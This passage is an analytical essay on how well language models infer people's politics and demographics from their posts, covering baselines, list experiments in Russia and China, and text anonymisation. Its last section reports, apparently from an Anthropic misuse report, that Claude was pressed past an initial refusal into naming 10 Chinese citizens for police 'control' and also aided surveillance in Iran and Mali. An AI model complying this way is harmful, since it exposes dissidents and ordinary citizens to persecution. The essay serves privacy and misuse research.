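All of these tests of political inference used models from 2024 and 2025. The models of late 2026 are much more capable in general, but recent privacy research has mostly tested them on other tasks. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested five current models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, as assistants that answer routine messages about hotels, travel and meals. Each assistant was given a sensitive fact about an invented user, such as an illness, a religion or money trouble. A separate model then had to guess that fact from the assistant's reply alone.

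GPT-6.1-Sol never named the sensitive fact when the prompt told it to protect the user's privacy. The other model could still name the fact within three guesses in about 25% of cases, after subtracting how often it did so when the assistant knew nothing sensitive. A case counted as a leak if any one of five replies revealed the fact. For example, a request for a fridge and a low-sugar breakfast could reveal diabetes.

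Political views were not among the ten attributes, so the result is not direct evidence of how well models infer them. It does suggest that current models are good at reading small practical hints of the kind that Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o look for. Their processed data are public, and rerunning their prompts with a 2026 model would be cheap. A better model would probably infer more from texts that contain some hint of politics, but it could not infer a party from a comment that contains no such hint.

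## How much of the accuracy is demographic guesswork

When GPT-4o correctly labels a Reddit user a Republican, it may be relying on opinions hinted at in the text, or it may have inferred only that the writer is an older man in a rural county and guessed what such men usually think. Lee and colleagues count both as successes in the scores they report. But a guess based on demographics (traits such as age, sex, place, religion and class) would be the same for a neighbour who shares those traits and votes the other way.

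### Counting only the gain

A researcher can test for demographic guesswork by predicting each person's party from demographics alone, then from demographics and text together. Only the improvement counts as evidence that the model inferred something about the person's views from the text.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 500 live in the countryside, 375 of them Republicans, and 500 live in a city, 375 of them Democrats. A model reads everyone's posts and names the right party for 78% of the people. Telling it where each person lives does not improve its accuracy. Without reading any posts, someone could be right 75% of the time by guessing Republican for everyone in the countryside and Democrat for everyone in the city. The model is only 3 percentage points more accurate than that, although it is 28 points more accurate than a coin toss.

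| People | Number | Right from place alone | Right from posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| In their area's majority party | 750 | 750 (100%) | 720 (96%) |
| In their area's minority party | 250 | 0 (0%) | 60 (24%) |
| All | 1,000 | 750 (75%) | 780 (78%) |

The model is 28 percentage points more accurate than a coin toss, and guessing from place alone would give 25 of those points. In the whole group, Republicans are about 3.5 times as likely as Democrats to be labeled "Republican" (the likelihood ratio). In the countryside, the ratio is only 1.3, because the model gives that label to 96% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats. The posts do help in a few cases. When the model labels someone in the countryside a Democrat, it is right two times in three, although only a quarter of the people there are Democrats.

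This can raise the model's accuracy even if the model isn't told where people live. If it could infer only whether people live in the city or the countryside from their posts, with 90% accuracy, it would still name the right party 70% of the time.

Accuracy can also miss a real gain. If someone's posts raise the estimated chance that they are a Republican from 75% to 90%, the predicted label stays the same, and so does the accuracy. Comparing AUC as well would help, and so would scoring only people who match on demographics, as Kosinski did with faces.

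Which demographic facts belong in the baseline depends on who is searching. A government with a population register already knows every named citizen's age, sex and address, so a model helps it only to the extent that the model's predictions are better than guesses based on those facts. The government doesn't have these facts for a pseudonymous account, so demographic clues in the text are new information. They can also help identify the writer. Staab and colleagues cite earlier research that found that a few attributes, such as location, gender and date of birth, can single out half of the US population.

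### The closest test so far

Lee and colleagues give no demographic baseline in their main results, so it is unknown how far GPT-4o's score of 0.799 on Reddit exceeds what demographics alone would predict. Bach and colleagues made this comparison in Germany and found that browsing records added little to demographic answers in identifying Green voters.

For language models, *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) came closest. The researchers used data from 5,775 people on Debate.org, the website Lee and colleagues also used. Users there could side with one of the two debaters, and the researchers turned these choices into statements such as "I disagree with the following: Climate change is a hoax." They sorted each person's statements by date and asked nine small open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, to predict the latest fifth.

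The models saw the proposition alone or with the person's profile details, earlier statements (16 on average), or both. The table gives the average macro F1 of the nine models.

| What the models saw | Politics | Religion | All topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition only | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.505 |
| Profile details | 0.575 | 0.631 | 0.560 |
| Earlier statements | 0.568 | 0.623 | 0.565 |
| Both | 0.585 | 0.657 | 0.578 |

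For politics, profile details alone raised the score by 0.074, and the person's earlier opinions alone raised it by 0.067. Adding the opinions to the profile details raised it by only another 0.010, or by 0.023 when the nine models voted on each answer, so the two kinds of information mostly overlapped.

This result probably understates what text can add. The profile details included the person's declared political ideology and religion, so the baseline already contained something close to the answer. Religion is hard to classify here because it is both a demographic category and a set of beliefs. The models were also small, and the best of them, Microsoft's Phi-4, gained 0.035 across all topics from the earlier opinions, about twice the average gain.

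In another respect the test favored the models, because they saw opinions people had openly stated. A post about a truck or a clinic would usually reveal less. It would be fairly easy to rerun the experiment with ordinary posts, a current model and no declared ideology, because Debate.org profiles also list age, education, ethnicity and income.

Models can guess votes from demographics alone. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) gave four models demographic profiles of Czech voters and no text by them. The predicted votes varied systematically with the profile, and education and age made the most difference. According to the paper, this is because every Czech election produces thousands of articles linking demographics to votes, and the models only had to compress them. Much less such material would exist about who opposes the government in a country that bans surveys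 on the subject.

### Inferring demographics from posts

To guess a person's politics from their demographics, a model first needs those demographics, which it can often infer from text. Staab and colleagues tested how well nine models could infer eight attributes, not including politics, from 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was correct 85.5% of the time, and its top three guesses included the right answer 95.2% of the time.

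The 85.5% accuracy applies only where a human reader could also infer an answer. The researchers had no statements from the users to check against, so they read the profiles themselves, recorded what they could infer, and kept the 1,066 labels of which they were at least "quite certain". That is about a quarter of the 4,160 labels possible for 520 people and eight attributes. The researchers had also picked forums where people were likely to reveal personal details. If a woman wrote about engines and both the human reader and GPT-4 took her for a man, the test would count GPT-4's answer as correct.

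*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) used labels that came from the users. Its system, which runs on GPT-4o, turns a person's posts into a network of linked facts, such as a part-time job or a tight budget, and queries the network about one attribute at a time. The researchers tested it on PANDORA, a collection of Reddit histories in which users displayed their age and sex in tags beside their names. After they removed comments that directly stated age or sex, 208 users and 93,591 comments remained.

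GraphProfiler got 84.6% of these answers right, including 80.8% for age and 88.5% for sex. Matching was lenient, so an age range counted as correct if it contained the true age. GPT-4o scored 92.1% when given the whole history and asked directly, as in Staab and colleagues' method, although seven histories were too long for it. AutoProfiler, a system of cooperating agents from *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025), finished only 144 of the 208 users and scored 57.0% with failures counted as errors.

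GraphProfiler cites the posts behind each guess, typically about 3% of a user's history. Khan and colleagues took 30 PANDORA users whose attributes it had inferred correctly, deleted every cited post and ran it again. It was still right 73% of the time, compared with 88% after they deleted the same number of random posts. Demographic clues therefore seem to recur throughout a long history. This makes them hard to strip out of the text before testing political inference, so comparing results with a baseline is more practical.

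A podcast transcript may reveal much less than a long posting history. In *SPARC*, Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026) gave models the words of two speakers and asked whether the speakers shared a sex, an age group or an accent. In the comparison across episodes, GPT-5-mini judged whether the sexes matched with an error rate of 38%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models also did better than chance on accent, but not clearly on age. Judging pairs is a different task from describing one person, so these figures are not directly comparable with those from Reddit.

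### What synthetic profiles can prove

Real profiles are too sensitive to publish, so many researchers test on invented people. The usual benchmark is SynthPAI, which Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*. GPT-4 wrote 300 personal profiles, and language models played these people in 103 discussion threads, producing 7,823 comments. The researchers instructed the models to write comments that strongly reflected the profile without stating its details. The table compares GPT-4's accuracy on these comments and on the real Reddit profiles.

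| Attribute | Real profiles | SynthPAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% | 92.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% | 79.2% |
| Location | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Age | 78.3% | 69.4% |
| Occupation | 71.6% | 73.9% |
| Education | 67.8% | 73.0% |
| Income | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| All | 85.5% | 76% |

The 18 models that Yukhymenko and colleagues tested on SynthPAI also ranked in much the same order as on real data, so it is useful for comparing models and methods. Anyone can also repeat the test without exposing a real person. On a slightly smaller set of SynthPAI profiles, GraphProfiler scored 86.7%, and GPT-4o scored 88.7% when prompted directly.

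These scores do not show how often real people reveal their traits, because the instructions required the comments to contain clues. The researchers also kept a label only if a human reader's inference from the comments matched the profile, which removed cases where the text suggested the wrong trait. That left 1,110 of a possible 2,400 labels. In a separate check, 40 people could tell the synthetic comments from real ones only 51.9% of the time. This is evidence that individual comments look realistic, but not that clues and traits correlate in them as they do in a population.

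That gap would be worse for politics. A model prompted to write as a conservative produces what it associates with conservatives, and a second model with similar associations can recover the label. Alizadeh and colleagues had GPT-4o write posts for invented X users. The conservatives' posts frequently mention church, country music and the flag, and the liberals' posts mention oat milk and avocado toast. A liberal who loves country music would be rare in such a dataset, however common they are in reality. High accuracy on synthetic dissidents would mainly show that the two models associate similar language with dissidents.

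### Guessing from a username

Alizadeh and colleagues gave web-browsing models the usernames of real X users and asked the models to infer each user's gender, age group and social class as well as their politics. GPT-4o got gender right for 78% of users, age group for 72% and social class for 88%. OpenAI's o3 scored 79%, 90% and 65%. Only the gender scores are clearly impressive. The "adult" age group ran from 25 to 64, and "middle class" ran from lower middle to upper middle, so always giving those two answers might have done about as well.

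The invented accounts gave the models little text to read. The researchers created 48, each with 30 posts published over 15 days, but X suspended 21 of them. On the remaining accounts, GPT-4o and o3 both got gender right 93% of the time. When they had to choose between liberal and conservative, GPT-4o was right 48% of the time and o3 52%, about what chance would give, even though the posts were stereotyped.

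The models predicted politics about as accurately for the suspended accounts, where only a name and picture were visible, as for the other accounts. The researchers suggest that the models may have relied on the name and picture for all the accounts. But there were so few accounts, and the scores were so close to chance, that the models may have inferred nothing about politics from either the names or the posts.

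Errors on these low-activity accounts also varied by gender and political leaning. A small web-browsing version of Llama 3 never labelled an account female and identified no conservatives correctly. GPT-4o was worse at recognising conservatives, while o3 was worse at recognising liberals. The researchers suspect a bias against accounts with little activity, because most of these gaps disappeared among the real users. Inactivity can't be the whole explanation, though, since GPT-4o was still significantly worse at recognising conservatives among the real users.

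When an account has no informative text, the best available estimate of its owner's politics is the average for people like them, and a name and a photo can suggest their sex, age and ethnicity. People who write guardedly, or hardly at all, are therefore the most likely to be assigned their group's typical politics.

### Who gets misjudged

A model that relies on demographics will make most of its mistakes about people who disagree with their group. In the invented example, the model was right about 96% of people in their area's majority party and 24% of the others. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Malone and colleagues report these two figures separately in their main results, although both had the data to do so for Debate.org. The closest evidence is that profile details sometimes made predictions worse. Adding them lowered the average macro F1 from 0.502 to 0.488 on 1,172 statements about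 entertainment, probably because the models overestimated how closely tastes in entertainment follow demographics.

Dialect could cause the same problem, since it can reveal a writer's region, class or ethnicity before the writer expresses any opinion. None of these studies reports separate political inference error rates for different dialects. Tsaprazlis and colleagues have accent labels, but an audio model assigned them. About 77% of the speakers had North American accents, and the researchers merged the other 15 varieties of English into one category because each was rare. Their results therefore cannot show whether a model misjudges Nigerian or Scottish speakers, for example, more often than others.

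The evidence on countries is nearly as thin. Alizadeh and colleagues drew their users from a survey in which 43% of people lived in the United Kingdom and 18% in the United States, with most of the rest in Canada, Spain, Italy and Portugal, but they do not break down the errors by country. They also used the labels "liberal" and "conservative" for every country, although in much of Europe "liberal" means someone who favours free markets. A model that applied the American meaning would mislabel such people even if it identified their views correctly.

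### From stereotypes to group suspicion

Suppose a country of a million people has a religious minority of 100,000. There are 500 dissidents in the minority and 900 among the other 900,000 people, so dissent is five times as common in the minority. Suppose also that a model can identify members of the minority perfectly but can tell nothing else about anyone, and that it flags every member of the minority.

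A model that flagged everyone in the minority would catch 500 of the 1,400 dissidents and wrongly flag 99,500 people. On a balanced test it would be right 63% of the time, and its likelihood ratio would be 3.6, a little below GPT-4o's figure of about 4 on Reddit. Yet its gain over a demographic baseline would be zero, because the flag doesn't distinguish dissidents from others within the minority and misses all 900 dissidents outside it. A researcher who saw only the scores might still conclude that the model had some ability to detect dissent.

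A real model would be less crude, but its errors would follow the same pattern to the extent that it relied on group membership. More posts would not correct these errors, since the posts would mostly confirm that the writer belongs to the minority. Police officers also stereotype people, but their prejudices may differ, and one officer may overrule another. A single model used on a whole population repeats the same mistake about everyone in the group.

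The mistakes can then look justified. If the police investigate mainly the people on the list, most of the dissidents they arrest will belong to the minority, and those arrests may become training labels for the next model. Loyal members of the minority could not clear themselves by being careful about what they write, because the flag never depended on their opinions.

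## People who conceal their views

A model that relies on group membership misses opponents who look like loyal citizens, and in authoritarian countries there may be many of them. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, pooled 21 studies that measured support for authoritarian governments both with a direct question and with a method that hides each person's answer. Direct questions overstated support by 14 percentage points on average. According to *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, which corrects some of the paper's figures, about half of such studies should find a gap between 4.5 and 23.9 points. In 13 studies of criticism of the government, people understated their criticism by about 8 points.

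All of these figures come from list experiments, and researchers disagree about how far to trust them.

### How a list experiment works

Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, describe an experiment they ran on about 1,600 Russians in January 2015. They divided them at random into two groups. Interviewers showed the control group the names of three politicians, Vladimir Zhirinovsky, Gennady Zyuganov and Sergei Mironov, and asked how many of them each person supported, but not which. The other group answered the same question about those three and Vladimir Putin.

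The control group supported 1.11 politicians on average, and the group whose list also included Putin supported 1.92. Because the lists were assigned at random, both groups should support the other three politicians equally. The extra 0.81 must therefore come from Putin, so an estimated 81% of people supported him. When interviewers asked directly, 86% said they did, and the difference was within the margin of error.

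Someone who answers "two" might support Putin and Zyuganov, or Mironov and Zhirinovsky, and nobody can tell which. But answering "all four" reveals that a person supports Putin, and answering "none" reveals that they don't. An opponent of Putin who supports none of the four must either admit it or lie, and the method is meant to spare them that choice. Researchers try to choose lists so that few people would answer "all" or "none".

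The privacy of a list experiment also makes its estimates less precise, because only half of the sample sees the sensitive item and the other items add noise. For a survey of 2,000 people, Blair and colleagues calculate a standard error of 4.1 points for a typical list experiment and 1.1 for a direct question. A list experiment would need about 28,000 people to be as precise as the direct question.

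### Large gaps in China

Two online surveys in China in 2020, each of about 2,000 people, found gaps roughly twice the average. The researchers used quotas to match the census on age, gender, income and province. The direct answers in the table are from June, and November's were almost the same.

| Statement | Direct question | List estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Supports Xi Jinping's leadership | 94% | 65 to 70% |
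| The government works for the people | 91% | About 65% |
| China's system of government is best | 86% | Just over 50% |
| Would not protest, out of fear | 8% | Nearly 40% |

The 8% is a share of the 64% who said they would not protest, or about 5% of all respondents. The researchers regard their estimates of support as upper bounds, because people who worry about online surveillance may not trust a list experiment either.

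Li, Lü and colleagues (2026), in *The shadow of social desirability bias*, report a smaller gap for county and district officials. In a 2015 list experiment that also named doctors, scientists, teachers and lawyers, an estimated 23.4% of people trusted these officials. In a separate 2014 survey, 37.8% rated their trust in them at 6 or more out of 10. The 14-point difference depends partly on the researchers' decision to count a 6 as trust, and a cut-off of 7 would have made it smaller.

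### The dispute over artificial deflation

Frye and colleagues repeated their Russian experiment from late 2020 to 2022, first after the poisoning of opposition politician Alexei Navalny and later during the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The gap for Putin grew to 20 points or more in most of the new surveys. Taken at face value, this would mean many more Russians were hiding their opposition.

But the researchers also ran placebo lists, which replaced Putin with someone Russians have no obvious reason to fear criticising. They used the Cuban leader Fidel Castro, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and Pavel Grudinin, a former Communist presidential candidate.

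| Survey | Name added to the list | Direct question | List estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Putin | 86% | 79 to 81% |
| 2015 | Castro | 60% | 51% |
| March 2021 | Putin | 63% | 40 to 44% |
| March 2021 | Castro | 56% | 34% |
| March 2021 | Navalny | 22% | 23% |
| June 2021 | Brezhnev | 61% | 39% |
| June 2021 | Grudinin | 30% | 18% |
| June 2022 | Putin | 84% | 55 to 63% |
| June 2022 | Castro | 54% | 23 to 40% |

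Castro lost about as much support as Putin when the question changed. Frye and colleagues attribute this to artificial deflation, in which people undercount the items on a list, and do so more as the list gets longer. They tentatively conclude that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested. The alternative is that Russians faked support for Castro, Brezhnev and Grudinin roughly as often as for Putin, yet felt free to be honest about Navalny shortly after his arrest.

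If lists underestimate support for everyone, as Frye and colleagues suggest, they should underestimate Navalny's too. Adding back the 12 points that Grudinin lost would put Navalny's support in March 2021 at 35%, which would mean many of his supporters were concealing their views. Frye and colleagues also allow that the underestimate might differ from one politician to the next, in which case their lists cannot measure anyone's popularity. That is hard to rule out, since the gap for Castro alone ranged from 9 to 31 points across years and types of list.

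Much of the apparent drop in support for Xi in the Chinese surveys could be deflation. The 31-point gap came from a list of statements instead of names, and the Chinese surveys also used statements. Their average gap was under 30 points, and the article that reports them describes no placebo list. However, the Russian interviews took place face to face, and online respondents may make different mistakes.

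Deflation lowers estimates, however, so it can't explain the last row of the Chinese table, where the list raised the share who fear protesting. Careless answers could both lower Xi's support and raise fear, since people who pick a number at random pull every estimate towards 50%. But about 60% of respondents would have to answer at random to lower his support from 94% to the list estimate, and over three quarters to raise fear from 5% to 40%. Leaving out inattentive respondents also made little difference, so some of the hidden fear is probably real.

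Other estimates of concealment are lower. In an online survey of 3,000 Russians, 71% supported the war in Ukraine when asked directly, while a list experiment put support at 61%. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025) cites recent evidence that people in autocracies hide their views less than scholars commonly assume, and that direct questions can sometimes work better than list experiments. The share of people hiding their opposition could plausibly range from a few per cent to more than a quarter, depending on the country, the year and the question.

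### No label for any one person

Even a perfect list experiment would not reveal which respondents are hidden opponents. LSE's *Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war* (2022) describes a list that combined the actions of the Russian army with payments to poor families, same-sex marriage and measures to prevent abortion. It notes that "no one will ever know if a given respondent supports the war". That protects the respondents, but it also means that researchers cannot check what a model infers about each of them from their posts, because there is almost no individual ground truth for concealed beliefs.

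Answers to direct questions are a poor measure of concealed views because their errors are not random. In the direct surveys that Li and colleagues analysed, people with health insurance or a pension were more likely to say they trusted local officials, but this relationship disappeared in the list experiment. A classifier trained on the direct answers would learn that pensioners trust officials, when they may only be more likely to say so.

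Researchers also do not know which people's answers to correct for concealment. Li and colleagues compared four earlier studies of China and found conflicting results on whether older people and Communist Party members were more likely to hide their views. Better-off and better-educated people seemed less likely to refuse to answer sensitive questions but more likely to give false answers.

Researchers could check a model's flags in bulk by running one list experiment on people the model had flagged and another on people it had not, then comparing the estimated shares of opponents. Deflation would matter less because it should lower both estimates. But Blair and colleagues calculate that a study of 2,000 people would reliably detect only a difference of more than 20 points between two groups. The model would therefore have to be quite good, and hidden opposition quite common, for such a test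 to detect a difference.

Organisers are too rare for list experiments to measure. In the Chinese survey from June 2020, 22% of people said outright that they would be willing to protest against the government, and very few of them can have gone on to organise anything. The list experiment on trust in county officials had 12,156 respondents and still had a margin of error of 5 percentage points, so it could not have detected a group that makes up 0.1% of the population. Estimates of widespread private disapproval are therefore almost no help in estimating the base rate for organisers, and the precision of a search for organisers depends on that rate.

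### What self-censorship removes

Blair and colleagues propose that people hide a view when they have someone in mind who could learn of it, prefers a different one and could punish them for disagreeing. These conditions apply more obviously to a public post under someone's own name than to an anonymous survey, so people probably conceal more in such posts.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that such adaptation limits how useful prediction is to a government. A government that sets a low threshold for calling someone a risk punishes innocent people and provokes a backlash, while one that sets a high threshold misses real opponents. The paper argues that better engineering and more data will not remove this dilemma, especially when threats are rare and people change their behaviour. In China, people have switched to coded language and moved from public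 posts to private chats. During the protests against covid restrictions in November 2022, demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper, which left censors no words to search for.

The dilemma exists for any classifier that makes mistakes, but a better classifier makes fewer mistakes of both kinds, so the argument doesn't show how many opponents a government would miss. Self-censorship is a more specific problem because it removes clues from the text and makes the labels less reliable.

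Suppose a town has 1,000 opponents of the government, of whom 100 criticise it openly and 900 write nothing critical. The police label the 100 as opponents and everyone else as loyal, and train a classifier on their posts. It flags 80 of the 100 open critics and 5% of everyone else, including 45 of the silent opponents. Its sensitivity is 80% by the police's labels, but it has found only 125 of the 1,000 opponents, so its real sensitivity is 12.5%. The police would count the 45 silent opponents it found as false alarms.

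People who avoid politics still write about cars, food and work, and a language model can look for clues there without the police's labels. This worked fairly well for US party alignment in Lee and colleagues' tests, but hidden opposition to a government may not be linked to particular tastes as party is in the United States.

In the Chinese list experiments, support for the government was higher among ethnic Han Chinese, Communist Party members and people with more education. It did not vary consistently with age, gender, income or living in a city. If support differs only by ethnicity, party membership and education, a model that reads everyday posts can do little more than guess those three traits. But this evidence is fairly weak, because list experiments are bad at detecting differences between groups and the surveys did not compare people's tastes or reading habits.

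### Experiments in hiding a trait

Researchers have tested whether rewriting a text can stop a model from inferring something about its author, but mostly for demographic traits. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) gave 240 US adults short comments from SynthPAI, a collection of synthetic Reddit-style posts. Each comment revealed one of eight traits, such as age or occupation. Participants guessed which traits a model could infer and did only slightly better than chance. The researchers then told them the trait and asked them to rewrite the comment to hide it without changing the comment's meaning.

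The rewrites worked 28% of the time. ChatGPT succeeded 50% of the time on the same task. Rescriber, a tool for removing personal details, found something to remove in 78% of the comments. It succeeded in 24% of those when it inserted placeholders and in 12% when it used vaguer words. In one case it changed "my wife" to "a family member", and the model still guessed that the writer was married.

People mostly failed to hide personal details from the model because they changed the wording but left the clue in. One comment described a ghost in Munich's Residenz, a former royal palace. ChatGPT changed this to "a famous palace" but kept the executed monarch and the ornate halls, and the model still identified the city as Munich. A participant who wrote about a "local ghost story spot" and an executed man succeeded in hiding the city.

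In a sample of 124 rewrites, paraphrasing was the most common strategy and the least successful, working in 37% of cases. Making the text ambiguous worked in 71%, using more general terms in 67%, and adding false or irrelevant details in 58%. These percentages overstate typical success rates because the researchers tried to pick equal numbers of successes and failures. The figures for ambiguity and false details also come from only about a dozen rewrites each.

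The rewrites seemed to lose little meaning. On a scale where 1 means nearly identical, most scored above 0.9 for similarity to the original, and the successful ones scored somewhat lower than the failures. But such a score can miss what matters to the writer. For example, the participant who hid Munich also removed the mention of the palace that the comment was about.

Automated tools do better. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents one that identifies a text's purpose, lists the clues to each trait and removes the clues that the purpose doesn't require. The table shows how often a language model inferred each trait from Reddit-style questions and answers before and after the tool rewrote them.

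| Trait | Original text | Rewritten text |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 89% | 73% |
| Education | 77% | 54% |
| Relationship status | 76% | 34% |
| Income | 74% | 75% |
| Location | 59% | 10% |
| Occupation | 57% | 20% |
| Place of birth | 55% | 10% |
| Age | 50% | 40% |
| All | 65% | 35% |

The rewritten texts scored 0.92 out of 1 for quality, a combined measure of meaning, readability and similar wording. On SynthPAI, the tool lowered accuracy from 61% to 41% with the same quality score. A rival method lowered it to 33% but scored only 0.72 for quality. A tool that just paraphrased lowered accuracy from 65% to 61% on the first set of texts, which fits what Wang and colleagues found with people.

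The tool hid location well but did little to hide gender and nothing to hide income. One reason is that a model can guess a trait with few possible values even without clues. Political alignment in a two-party country also has few possible values, so it is closer to gender than to location.

*Stop Tracking Me!* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger drop in accuracy, from around 50% to below 5%, on models whose internal probabilities the researchers could read. Besides rewriting each text, they added a string of words to the end, chosen by trial and error to make the model begin its answer with "I" and then refuse. Guessing would score far above 5% on a trait such as gender, so the result mainly shows that the model declined to answer. A government could delete the added words or train its own model not to refuse, and a strange string at the end of a post could suggest that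 the author has something to hide.

Someone hiding from a government also has reason not to send their drafts to a company's chatbot. In *AgentStealth*, Shao, Pu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model that can rewrite text on the user's own device. They report that it hid traits such as age, gender, location and marital status 12.3% more effectively than existing methods and preserved the text 6.8% better.

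The experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Shen and colleagues covered the same eight traits, which did not include politics, and Shao and colleagues do not name it among theirs. The results apply to political inference mainly where a model would guess someone's politics from their demographics. Opinions might be harder to hide than a home town, because they can affect which subjects a person raises and what they find funny or annoying, not just a few revealing nouns.

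Hiding one's views is probably harder over a long posting history than the experiments on single comments suggest. If five of someone's posts contain a clue and each rewrite has an independent 50% chance of removing it, all five rewrites will succeed only about 3% of the time. One missed post may be enough to reveal the person's views, and Khan and colleagues found that clues to demographic traits tend to recur throughout a long history.

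In other ways, the experiments make hiding one's views look harder than it is. Participants had nothing at stake and had to rewrite other people's comments while preserving the meaning. Someone who fears arrest can take more care, post praise for the government as cover, or not post at all.

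## Reported use by governments

Security agencies do not publish tests of how well they find dissidents. Most of what outsiders know about their use of language models comes from the companies that run the models, which can investigate and ban suspicious customers. The fullest account so far is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). Its chapter on surveillance describes how people working for governments, or selling to them, used Claude in operations that the company stopped between January and July 2026.

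Anthropic gives no accuracy figure for any of these operations. It could see some of what the operators asked for and what Claude produced, but not whether the people Claude described held the views in question. The cases do show that governments were mostly looking for people who had already criticised them in public.

### Iran: 39 accounts

Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two linked units that it tied, with high confidence, to Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit used Claude to run a social network analysis of 155,216 tweets. The analysis named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.

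Social network analysis maps who mentions, follows or replies to whom, and is good at finding accounts that many others interact with. An account has to be active in public to stand out this way, so the 39 were probably prominent critics rather than people whose opposition Claude inferred from hints. The operators also had Claude assess what they regarded as opposition sentiment in posts, but that could just mean recognising criticism.

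A hit rate can't be calculated from these numbers because Anthropic doesn't report how many people wrote the tweets, how the unit chose them, or whether it already knew of the 39 accounts. If the unit had collected the tweets by searching for opposition slogans, almost everyone in the set would have been a critic, and nearly any choice of 39 accounts would have looked accurate.

The second unit, based in Qom, mostly tried to identify people. It used Claude to build tools for finding out who was behind a messaging account or phone number, and a browser extension, disguised as a prayer-times utility, that harvested users' identities from social networks. Identifying someone who criticizes the government under a pseudonym takes no political inference, because they have already stated their beliefs. A security agency may well find this more useful than a guess about the beliefs of someone who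 has kept quiet.

Both units entered data into a shared case-management system called Arman, where a person's file included their national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts. The first unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year. That is about one in 14,000 people in the country, which suggests that officers picked people before profiling them. The units also vetted candidates for official positions. Nothing in Anthropic's account indicates that Claude judged any candidate's beliefs, though vetting can be a search for concealed disloyalty.

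### China: 10 names

The Chinese state calls the suppression of unrest and dissent "stability maintenance". Anthropic describes three linked operations of this kind by people connected to city police and state security. In one, a police academy student asked Claude for a weekly stability maintenance report. Claude refused, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named 10 private citizens as targets for "control". This control included stopping people from filing petitions, summoning them for coercive questioning and closely monitoring their movements and communications.

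These were private citizens and not well-known activists, but identifying them need not have involved inferring hidden opposition. Anthropic describes the operators as trying to identify citizens likely to file a grievance, so that officials could intercept them first. Petitioners take grievances to higher authorities, and many have done so before. Whether someone with a record of petitioning will do so again is fairly easy to predict without estimating what they think of the Communist Party.

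It is also unclear how much Claude contributed. It may have picked the 10 people out of a larger group, or it may only have assigned categories to names the student supplied. Anthropic doesn't report whether any police force received the guidance or acted on it.

The other two operations had clearer targets. A city's cyber police unit used Claude to produce daily reports on politically sensitive incidents and tracked "Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher", an overseas account that publishes protest footage from inside China. A local state security bureau profiled activists abroad and asked for the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. It also wrote a manual for the rest of the office on using AI.

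### Mali: 25 million SIM cards

A single Claude subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako working with Mali's state intelligence service, used Claude to build a platform called Lakana 360. It monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. Officers can request a dossier on any phone number, and a language model writes it. The subscriber had the warrant requirement removed from the dossier feature.

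Claude helped design the software but did not analyse anyone's data. The deployed platform uses models installed on the government's own machines, so banning the consultant's account stopped the design work but not the platform.

Of the three cases, this platform has the most potential to find people who have not already drawn attention. It flags users of encryption and virtual private networks (VPNs) and is designed to infer secret meetings. These are guesses about hidden behaviour, and they are closer to searching for organisers than for people with private doubts. They are also weak indicators, because people use VPNs and meet in secret for non-political reasons, such as watching football or having an affair.

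Like SKYNET, the platform applies such guesses to a whole population. If 1,000 of the 25 million SIM cards belonged to organisers, and the platform flagged 80% of those and 0.1% of the rest, about 3% of its flags would be correct. The real rates are unknown, and the consultant may never have measured them. An officer who looks up one number at a time would avoid most of this problem only if there was already good reason to suspect that number.

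### Cases closer to inference

Two other operations in Anthropic's chapter bear more directly on unstated beliefs. In one, an account was building a commercial platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. Anthropic banned the account in June 2026 and links it to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, which appears to be an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor. The operator gave Claude batches of posts and asked for each poster's location, demographic group and political leaning, with a confidence rating for each answer. The system then sorted members of the diaspora into supporters and opponents of the government.

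Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4o nearly the same task, including the confidence ratings, but here there were no party labels to check the answers against. Claude's confidence ratings may therefore have been well calibrated or nearly worthless. Many of the posts may also have been openly political, in which case Claude was only identifying beliefs that people had stated.

The vendor also seems to have been training or testing a classifier, because Anthropic mentions both tracked hashtags and a "synthetic training corpus". If that corpus consisted of invented posts, good results on it would be weak evidence of accuracy on real Iranians. The same limit applies to a model's success with synthetic dissidents. Anthropic caught the platform at the pilot stage and found no evidence that anyone had used the later stages against real targets.

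In the other operation, an operator aligned with the Chinese government used Claude to analyse chatter from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels to recruit informants on Uyghur armed units in Syria. Claude picked out people who might be vulnerable because of money trouble, separation from their families or "ideological disillusionment". This last category comes closest to inferring a concealed belief, since someone disillusioned with an armed group has good reason to hide it, although they were hiding it from their comrades and not from China.

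A recruiter can also tolerate many errors. If nine out of ten people who seem disillusioned turn out to be loyal, the recruiter has wasted some messages and perhaps alerted the group, but recruiting the tenth may be worth it. Anthropic describes the recruitment attempts but does not report how many people agreed, which would have provided a crude check on Claude's judgement.

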